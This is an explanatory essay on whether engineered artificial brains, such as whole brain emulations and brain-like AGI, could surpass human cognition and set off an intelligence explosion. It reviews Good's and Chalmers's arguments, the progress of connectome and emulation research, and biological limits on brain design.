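# Could engineered artificial brains exceed human cognition, and would that cause an intelligence explosion?

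## The argument and the terms it needs

An artificial brain is an engineered system that does what a brain does by using a brain's structure or working principles. Nobody has yet built one that matches a person. Since the 1960s, some statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that if someone did, engineers would then build a better one, which would take over the work of designing brains. They expect that machine intelligence would then rise far past the human level, perhaps very quickly. Such a rise is usually called an intelligence explosion.

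It is possible to accept one part of this argument and reject another. For example, someone can expect artificial brains to outthink people one day and still expect progress to stay gradual. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "artificial brain" and "exceed" in different senses.

### Kinds of artificial brain, and how language models differ

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces one particular brain's internal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means that works. An emulation matches them by running the same causal steps as the system, down to a chosen level of biological detail. It therefore needs an accurate connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections,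 as well as several kinds of cell and a time resolution fine enough to follow single nerve impulses. The threshold for calling an emulation "whole" is a convention. Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90% of the brain's neurons, while the web edition of the report sets the threshold at 95%.

Emulating a brain involves two largely independent problems, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains. One is scanning a particular brain to find out which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. The other is working out how the brain's parts function, so that the scan can be turned into a running emulation.

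Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle most kinds of cognitive work. Building brain-like AGI does not require scanning anyone's brain. Its developers would build the brain's learning and decision principles into a new system, which would start without any person's memories and would have to learn, much as a child does. This work overlaps with research on whole brain emulation. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, researchers can reach emulation only through partial understandings of the brain, which AI developers could use before any emulation exists.

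Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips that, like neural tissue, keep memory and computation in the same place. An ordinary computer keeps them apart and uses energy to move data between them, which adds up when trillions of connections keep changing. *AHaH Computing* gives the example of an IBM simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion connections. It ran on 147,456 processors, which would draw about 2.9 megawatts. Simulating a human-scale cortex in real time on the same technology would take over 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Those figures describe the hardware of that period, but they show why engineers wanted a different sort of chip. A neuromorphic chip could run an emulation or a brain-like AGI, but it would need a suitable program to be any more intelligent than other chips.

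A large language model (LLM) is none of these things. Developers train it first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Its artificial neural network is loosely based on the biological idea of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. But developers do not copy the wiring from a connectome or try to reproduce how the brain learns, and they normally run the model on conventional processors.

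Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the gap with an LLM trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary simply holds too little information to pin down the brain that wrote it. (None of this means that an LLM must be less capable than an emulation, only that whatever it can do, it does by another route.)

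### The brain in figures

Most accounts put the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion, of which Zanichelli and colleagues place 69 billion in the cerebellum and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The total is less certain than its wide use suggests. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. The brain has between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. For the neocortex alone, Zanichelli and colleagues cite 164 trillion, give or take 17%.

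The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy. *The restless brain* reports that hard thinking often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% over the resting level.

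Neurons signal with brief electrical impulses, or spikes. In human recordings they typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at baseline, and some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more during a task. Writers on machine intelligence usually take 200 spikes a second as the maximum. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* compares that figure with a microprocessor's 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Human neurons grown from stem cells have exceeded 200 spikes a second, reaching 588 in *Long-term morphological and functional dynamics of human stem cell-derived neuronal networks*, but that figure comes from the gap between two successive spikes, so it describes a brief burst rather than a sustained rate. A spike and a processor cycle are also not equivalent units of work, so the difference in rates does not mean that a computer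 thinks ten million times faster.

Signals also take time to cross the brain. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports speeds of up to 27 metres a second along cortical fibres in monkeys, and infers about 30 for the thickest long-distance fibres in people. Most human connections are slower than that. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) stimulated the brains of 17 patients through implanted electrodes and found mainly slow connections alongside a few fast ones. Signals can travel much more slowly over short distances within the cortex. *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells* records estimates of 0.1 to 0.5 metres a second for sideways connections in the cat's visual cortex.

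### What would count as exceeding human cognition

A machine could exceed human cognition by outdoing an average adult, the best person in every field, or humanity working together. A "human-level" machine can do the cognitive work of a capable adult across most domains at similar speed, which puts it near the bottom of that range. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in almost all cognitive work.

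Outdoing humanity as a whole is harder than outdoing any one person, because people divide up their work, check each other and write things down. How much harder depends on the field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 work on it or in neighbouring specialisms. A machine could overtake that community long before it overtook science in general.

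A machine might exceed human minds in speed, number or quality. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) describes a hypothetical emulation that runs at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do about a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Machines might also be more numerous, since engineers can copy a trained system with its skills intact, while every human expert has to start from birth. Or a machine might have an architecture or a way of learning that leads to ideas no number of ordinary minds would reach, however long they had.

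An artificial brain could exceed humans in speed without exceeding them in insight. A sped-up emulation of an average adult would beat the best specialist at anything limited by time, but it might not beat anyone at a problem limited by insight.

### From Good to Chalmers

The classic statement of the argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later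 quotations often drop this condition.

Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both. The machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, and its instructors would teach it like a child, through positive and negative reinforcement. Ultraintelligent machines would then design its successors, and Good declined to guess what principles those would use. Understanding the brain would therefore help start the process, but may not be needed afterward.

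Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he replied that if engineers could build one, it was fairly probable that they could achieve ultraintelligence for double the cost. He thought it more likely than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century.

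In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider audience under the name "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he quoted Good's argument and insisted that rapid technical progress would not be a singularity without the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which he considered its essential feature.

The most careful version is that of the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Extra speed on its own does not count as extra intelligence for Chalmers. The argument then has three steps:

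- There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is a disaster, a lack of will or a deliberate effort at prevention that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have.

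Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will become able to emulate it, and a good enough emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The extension premise rests on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

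The argument for the amplification premise uses mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If each system can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series never stops and eventually reaches AI++. To keep the steps from shrinking to nothing, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio. If each system were 10% more intelligent than the one before, for instance, the 49th improvement would bring the total gain above a hundredfold. This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

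For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can be multiplied by 1.1, Chalmers gives a version of the argument that can do without the word "intelligence". It needs one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, since programs that are better at programming can write still better ones. It also needs some other capacity that people care about and that rises along with the first.

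Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Physical limits would stop the doubling well before that. Either explosion could happen without the other, since machines could get faster without getting smarter, or smarter without getting faster.

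### Five premises

Applied to artificial brains, the argument needs finer steps than Chalmers's three:

1. Researchers can copy a human brain, or understand one well enough to build a working equivalent.
2. The human brain is not the best possible brain.
3. The method that builds the equivalent can be extended to build something better.
4. A better brain is better at designing brains.
5. The change would therefore be fast or sudden.

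Premise 1 is the equivalence premise restricted to brains. Premises 2 and 3 split the extension premise, since cognition beyond the human level might be possible but not practically reachable by the method that achieved human level. Premise 4 is the core of the amplification premise. Premise 5 corresponds to "soon after" and, as the "therefore" shows, is partly an inference from the earlier premises.

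Human-level artificial brains require only premise 1, while superhuman ones require the first three premises. Artificial brains that surpass people only in speed or number require weaker forms of premises 2 and 3, because faster or more plentiful hardware would be enough without a better design. Neither conclusion depends on premise 4. Without it, human engineers could still improve artificial brains at a human pace, and might reach superintelligence after a long time.

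Premise 4 introduces recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Each round might take longer than the last, so this process alone need not produce an explosion. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which progress speeds up and carries systems far past human level, and it requires all five premises. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers also included "rapid" in the definition. "Sudden" is a stronger claim than "rapid". Takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, could be short and still follow a trend that people had watched for years. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time.

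Unlike the other premises, Premise 1 is not necessary for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on how AI first arrives, so it could be through machine learning as well as emulation. If LLMs or their descendants reached human level first, the later premises could be restated with "AI system" in place of "brain", and whether an explosion would follow would be just as open a question. Chalmers adds that in principle the process need not start at human level, as long as some system can improve itself or design a better successor.

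## Copying a brain and understanding one

Researchers could make the first premise true either by copying a brain or by understanding one. Copying means reproducing one brain in enough detail that the copy works, even if nobody can say why. Understanding means knowing the brain's principles well enough to build a new system on them. The difference matters most for the third premise, that people can extend the method to build something better, because someone with a perfect copy has no obvious way to improve on it.

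### The extension premise

Chalmers supports the extension premise with an argument in three steps:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI more intelligent than any human.

The last two steps follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the whole argument depends on whether the first method that works will be extendible.

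Copying a brain more accurately might not lead to greater-than-human intelligence. Chalmers makes a similar point about biological reproduction, which already produces human-level intelligence, but better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Improving a crude emulation might well make it more intelligent, because a crude copy would presumably work badly. But once the copy behaves as the original does, further accuracy would not make it more intelligent.

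Chalmers thinks other methods are more promising. Programmers can improve almost any program. Researchers can improve a machine learning algorithm or run it for longer, and they can do much the same with artificial evolution.

Even if emulation came first, Chalmers expects it would soon lead to an extendible method. Emulated researchers might find one, especially if they ran on fast hardware or worked in large groups. Engineers might modify the emulations, or neuroscientists might use them to learn how brains work. An opponent could still hold that humans are at a limit of possible intelligence, that they are at a local peak with no easy path upward, or that they can create intelligence only up to their own level. Chalmers finds none of these possibilities very plausible, but does not rule them out.

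This reply makes the third premise a different sort of claim for emulation than for machine learning. Extending a learning algorithm is ordinary engineering, but improving on an emulation requires research, and how long that takes depends on how much engineers can do with a brain they do not understand.

### Improving a brain nobody understands

Suppose engineers had a working emulation of a good scientist but no theory of how it worked. They could still copy it and run it faster as hardware improved. A thousand copies would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, but the engineers could add variety by scanning several outstanding people instead of one.

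The engineers could also make random changes, test the results and keep whatever helped. Evolution produced the human brain by blind trial and error, so this can work in principle. Unlike evolution, the engineers could undo any change and try thousands at once. But the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses to adjust, and testing each change could be slow. A memory test takes minutes, but finding out whether an emulation has become a better scientist could take months of its working time.

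A simulated fly gives some idea of what such edits do. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a fly's connectome into a running network, put it in a virtual body and removed neurons. The intact fly found all three sources of an odour. With 5 to 20% of its neurons removed at random, it still found more than two on average. When the researchers instead removed the 1% of neurons with the most synapses, it found none and its legs almost stopped moving. So a copy can tolerate a lot of random damage and still be very sensitive to changes to particular neurons.

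One of their edits did help. In the unedited network, any odour set off 68% of the Kenyon cells, which encode smells, whereas in a living fly it sets off 5 to 10%. The researchers weakened one class of synapse step by step, and at 15% of its original strength the network's response fell within the living fly's range. This was trial and error, but they had only one setting to adjust, and earlier experiments on living flies had suggested which synapses to suspect and what result to aim for. Engineers trying to improve on the best human brain would have no living example of the result they wanted.

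More ambitious changes need more understanding. To enlarge the cortex, for example, engineers would have to know what the new tissue should connect to and how it would learn to do anything useful.

They might not need to understand the whole brain, though. The developers of large language models cannot explain what most of the connection strengths in a model do, but they still build better models because they control the training process that sets those strengths. Someone with an emulation would have the finished product of a lifetime's learning, and perhaps equations for how each synapse changes, but might not know why those changes add up to a mind that learns. Researchers can extend a method if it gives them control over how the system becomes intelligent, but a scan does not give them that control.

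### How close anyone is to a copy

No model yet comes close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues, who require an emulation to reproduce a brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, grade models on seven features:

- the accuracy of the wiring
- the share of neurons included
- the variety of cell types
- plasticity, meaning how connections change with experience
- the detail of each model neuron
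- neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits behave
- the resolution in time

The scale for plasticity, for instance, runs from fixed connections to connections that grow and disappear. A model that meets the minimum on every feature is only a candidate, because its faithfulness to the real brain is measured separately. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on a broader set of ten features, none did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

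Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, about ten datasets | About half of all neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete brain and nerve cord, one male and one female | Tens of thousands of neurons |
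| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 120,000 neurons | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully proofread | Very small samples from patients |

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original worm connectome cost $16,500, against about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The web edition of their report, State of Brain Emulation 2025, shows the cost per neuron falling toward $1 by 2030 and gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. Costs from fish may not carry over to mammals, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, which makes tracing errors harder to correct.

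Software now does more of that correction. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Google's PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate a cubic millimetre takes nearly 15,000 hours, and a human brain contains more than a million cubic millimetres. The work can run in parallel, so the obstacle is money and computers more than any limit in principle. Storing the images is another expense, since scanning a human brain at 10 nanometres would produce at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) of data before compression.

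Recording activity is harder to scale up. Researchers can scan preserved tissue slowly, but they have to record from a living brain while it works, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to rule out complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. A wiring map can't replace these recordings because it shows which neurons connect, but usually not which receptors and ion channels they have. These affect how strongly and how quickly a neuron responds. State of Brain Emulation 2025 therefore names experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Researchers hope to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply the rules to larger brains.

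Researchers published the worm's connectome, or wiring map, in 1986 after 15 years of work, but there is still no complete digital worm. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Its developers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings. The virtual worm then zigzagged toward a chemical attractant as a real one does, but it does little else. Another group's artificial neural networks, trained on recordings from 284 worms, could predict neural activity for at most about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting nine times as many steps would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

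Part of the trouble is that signals in the worm do not simply follow the wiring. When researchers stimulated single neurons and measured the responses across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, signals often took paths that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. No existing worm model includes neuropeptides, a large class of these chemicals.

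Sceptics also cite the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain and fell short of several of its original goals. State of Brain Emulation 2025 replies that in 2005 nobody had even a computer model of a worm, whereas researchers now have complete insect connectomes and several prototype models. This progress is a good reason not to treat Blue Brain's record as a forecast, but it does not explain why the worm has been so hard to simulate, since its wiring was already known in 2005.

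The most impressive results so far have come from the fly. An influential model from 2024 treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. It predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) accepts it as a genuine whole-brain model, though the nervous system is small and the modeled neurons are highly simplified.

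In 2026 several groups connected such models to simulated bodies. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that heads for food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. A few of the brain model's outputs work like a car's steering wheel and pedals, while separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The fly has a simulated visual system, but what it sees has little effect on its behavior. The simulation largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones. Jin, Zhu and colleagues instead used the connectome as the layout of a controller, which they trained to move a simulated body (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, 2026).

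Training makes it hard to tell how much the biological wiring contributes. Minnick and colleagues cite a project that connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly. After enthusiasts posted videos of fly brains playing video games, Mineault (2026) looked into how the demonstrations worked. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, he wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" and reported that most of the demonstrations with available code had no full loop from sensation to movement.

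Minnick and colleagues avoided the problem by not training their network. It has 172,433 neurons from a brain and nerve cord, and every setting comes from the 2024 model. Across nine arenas, 20 simulated flies reached 95% of the odour sources. Both the real wiring and sensory feedback made a large difference. When the researchers shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they excite or inhibit, the flies reached only 18%. When they replayed an intact fly's leg commands without sensory feedback, the body reached 2%.

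However, a hand-written rule chose which way to turn by comparing the odour on the left and right, and the brain supplied only a number for how attractive the odour was. When the researchers fixed that number close to its normal value, even flies with shuffled wiring found 2.55 of three sources on average. They also tested 15 pathways whose function is known from living flies, and seven behaved as expected. Some failures had identifiable causes. For instance, the escape signal did not reach the muscles because in a real fly it crosses an electrical synapse, which the connectome does not record.

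The mouse simulations are much larger, and further from being copies of any animal. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex in its resting state, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, far more detail than the fly models have, and ran 32 times slower than a real brain. The wiring came from databases of cell types and connections, since nobody has a complete connectome of a mouse. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation, told GeekWire that it lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and cautioned that running a simulation this large does not make it complete or accurate.

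*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores. The team used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small region contains and how likely regions are to connect, then drew the individual connections at random. To save memory, the program can discard a synapse and regenerate it from the same random seed when a signal arrives. This works only because the synapses never change. If a brain had learned anything, its connections could not be regenerated from a seed, so the program would have to store them. CerebroSim shows that a computer can handle that many simple neurons, and it produces firing patterns for normal and epileptic tissue, but it does not reproduce any person's memories or skills.

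In September 2026, Google Research released a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues found such data to be exceptionally rare, and it may help emulation more than another increase in scale would. The Allen Institute says emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away.

### Is there a simple algorithm to find?

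Brain-like AGI would require far less data about any one brain. Researchers could combine findings from many people and animals and leave out whatever proved irrelevant, but they would need a theory of how the brain works. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that the core of that theory may be fairly simple, because the cortex starts with almost no knowledge and learns through roughly the same algorithm everywhere. He goes further and infers that the change could be sudden. If he is right about the simplicity, the third premise is much easier to meet, since anyone who had the algorithm could give it more neurons or more training, or try to improve the learning rule.

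The idea of a uniform cortex goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that every part of the neocortex performs the same basic operation and that areas differ mainly in what they connect to. Most of the neocortex has the same six layers, with similar cell types and similar connections between layers.

Experiments also suggest that much of what a cortical area does depends on the input it gets. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur studied ferrets whose optic nerve fibres had been redirected into the hearing pathway soon after birth. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells tuned to the angle of a line, as visual cortex normally does, though in a less orderly arrangement. In *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans* (1997), Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt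 the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age, which caused errors in reading Braille.

The human genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain, so it must instead contain rules for growing and training one. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it holds less than 800 megabytes. Listing the target of every synapse in a brain with 86 billion neurons would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 3.6 quadrillion bits for 100 trillion synapses. That is roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity, some of which is needed for the rest of the body.

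This rules out a detailed blueprint, but a program of several hundred megabytes could still be very complicated. Anthony Zador drew a different lesson from the same limit in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He argued that evolution has compressed much useful structure into the wiring rules, and that this is why many animals can do so much soon after birth. If he is right, someone who knew only the learning algorithm would be missing much of what makes brains capable.

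One argument holds that human intelligence cannot have needed many new inventions, because the human and chimpanzee lineages separated only perhaps seven million years ago, or about 300,000 human generations. The genomes differ by some 35 million single letters and 5 million insertions and deletions, most of which probably have no effect on the brain. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, so most of the difference may come from having more of the same cortex, along with a few adjustments. This is good evidence that the step from ape to human was a small change in design. It is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to design an ape brain, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years and which nobody yet knows how to build.

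Some evidence also suggests that the cortex is less uniform than Mountcastle supposed. Motor cortex has little or none of the layer that receives most of the input in sensory areas. *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (Tasic et al., 2018) compared the genes active in two distant areas of mouse cortex. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron appeared in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one. Some differences between areas also arise before sensory input could have shaped them. Mice with a mutation that keeps the normal sensory fibres from reaching the cortex still develop early boundaries between areas.

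A common algorithm is still possible, because evolution could have given each area its own settings for the same basic procedure, much as engineers adjust one type of neural network for images and for sound. The ferret results, including the untidy maps, fit that reading. But if the settings took evolution a long time to find, engineers would also need to find them or substitutes for them.

The cortex also works with other parts of the brain. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and deeper structures control sleep, hunger, attention and reward. Newborn babies follow face-like patterns with their eyes in their first hour, before the cortex has had time to learn what a face is, so something innate must direct their attention. Byrnes accepts this, and distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn from older circuits that steer the learning. A builder could omit the circuits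 for breathing and digestion, but would need some kind of replacement for those that determine what is worth learning.

Researchers do not agree on what the cortical circuit computes. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean suggested in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) that the search for a single operation may be a mistake, and that the cortex may combine a varied set of basic computations in different ways. Others think the cortex mainly predicts its own input and learns from the errors. The evidence so far seems to favour a shared learning procedure with important local differences, but this describes only the general form of a theory, which engineers cannot build from.

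Partial copies could help researchers understand how the brain works. In a running model, they can silence any neuron and record all the others, which they cannot do in a living brain. Models of fly brains have already yielded predictions that experiments confirmed. But flies lack the neocortex that mice have, and so far researchers have mapped about 0.2% of a mouse brain at the level of individual synapses.

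## Has evolution already made the brain as good as it can be?

The second premise is that the human brain is not already as good as a brain can be. If it were, even a complete theory of the brain would not let anyone build a better one. The best arguments against this premise come from biology, and most concern the difficulty of wiring a very large number of neurons together.

### The case that the brain is near its limit

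Adding neurons is the obvious way to improve a brain, but it also makes the brain bigger, so signals have further to travel. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. In most mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons, spaced further apart. A thicker axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) conducts faster, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%. Thicker axons also take up more space, and if those joining the two halves of the brain thickened enough to cancel the extra delay, they would push the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

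In species with larger brains, each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others, which limits the amount of wiring, but wiring still takes up a larger share of the brain. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that white matter, which contains the long-distance wiring, makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. If this trend continued, it would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human size.

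In 1995, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, tried to calculate the best compromise. They treated thinking as comparing each new signal with everything in memory, so that a better brain is one whose signals can reach all its synapses sooner. If a brain has M synapses and each neuron connects to I others, a signal needs about log M / log I steps to reach any of them, and each step costs about 2 milliseconds at a synapse. More connections mean fewer steps, but they also make the brain bigger, so signals spend longer travelling. With a quadrillion synapses and signals that travel at 10 metres a second, the rounded figures are:

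| Connections per neuron | Steps | Brain diameter | Time at synapses | Time travelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (human) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| All of them | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The human arrangement is by far the fastest of the three. Cochrane and colleagues also found little to gain from a bigger brain with thicker axons. On an optimistic assumption, quadrupling the brain's volume would double the speed of signals, but they would have to travel about 1.6 times as far, so the brain would work only about 25% faster. Extra blood vessels would cut the gain to 15%. At eight times the volume, the brain would perform 12% worse than it does now.

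Smaller neurons, packed closer together, would shorten the wiring, but they would also be noisier. An axon carries a spike by opening ion channels, tiny gates in its membrane, and random molecular motion sometimes opens one at the wrong moment. A thick axon has so many channels that one error makes no difference, but in a very thin axon a single error can set off a false spike. Making the channels harder to open would reduce the noise, but each spike would then use more energy.

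Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, modelled this with the ion channels of both squid and rodents. One squid-type axon, 0.2 micrometres wide, produced about one false spike a second. Errors in timing also built up along its length, so that after 2 millimetres each spike carried about 2.6 bits of information, down from 3.5. Below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, false spikes become frequent enough to disrupt communication altogether. Many of the axons that link nearby neurons in the cortex average 0.3 micrometres, which leaves some room to shrink but not a lot. (Laughlin has also given a limit of 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* lists 0.15 for mammals, so the figure depends partly on how much noise counts as too much.)

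Cell bodies have a similar problem. In simulations reported in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired spontaneously more than 10 times a second. They were probably also too small to hold the mitochondria needed to power them.

Separate lineages may have evolved similar brain circuits because there is little left to improve. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have very different-looking brains, but that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory share the same basic arrangement.

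### How firm the limit is

Even on these models, a brain made of neurons could outperform the human brain. Cochrane and colleagues conclude that the human brain is within 10 to 20% of its maximum, although their own graph shows it 20 to 30% below an optimum at about twice its present volume. Hofman puts the peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human volume. Taken at face value, both models support the second premise, and differ from its defenders' view only in how much there is to gain.

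They are not very good evidence of how much there is to gain, either. Cochrane and colleagues define intelligence by how much memory a brain can consult and how quickly, and deliberately leave out how cleverly it uses what it finds. By their definition, learning a better way to solve equations would not make someone more intelligent. Hofman's model extrapolates from living primates. In it, as the brain grows, the space for everything outside the cortex grows at first, then shrinks as the cortex and its wiring take up more of the room. He treats that turning point as the peak of processing capacity, which assumes that a much larger brain would keep the same design.

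Heat matters less than one might expect. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, calculated how much heat neurons produce as they pump out the sodium that enters with every spike, and how quickly blood carries it away. Blood reaches every part of the brain, so a large brain doesn't have to cool only through the scalp, where having less surface for its volume would be a serious problem. In the model, deep tissue is only 0.1 to 0.2°C warmer than the blood in most mammals, and brain size has little effect. Axons would overheat the brain only if they were thinner than about 0.026 micrometres, and noise would make them useless well before they were that thin.

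Karbowski concludes that heat does not restrict brain size "in any significant way" and that brains could in principle be heavier than 5 kilograms, which he gives as the largest known. Sperm whale brains can already weigh 8 kilograms, according to *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*. Cochrane and colleagues also found that heat alone would not limit brain size until the brain was ten times its present diameter, even though they assumed that the brain produces 50 watts, more than double the usual figure.

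A large brain may still have to work more slowly. Karbowski estimated from measurements of brain glucose use that neurons fire an average of 6.2 times a second in mice and 1.7 times a second in people.

Birds are an exception to the argument from similar circuits. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Primates pack neurons much more tightly than rodents do. According to Scientific American, a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain. So evolution has improved on the usual mammalian packing at least twice, and nobody has shown that the human version can't be improved on. Laughlin himself doubts that there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

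### Which limits an engineer would escape

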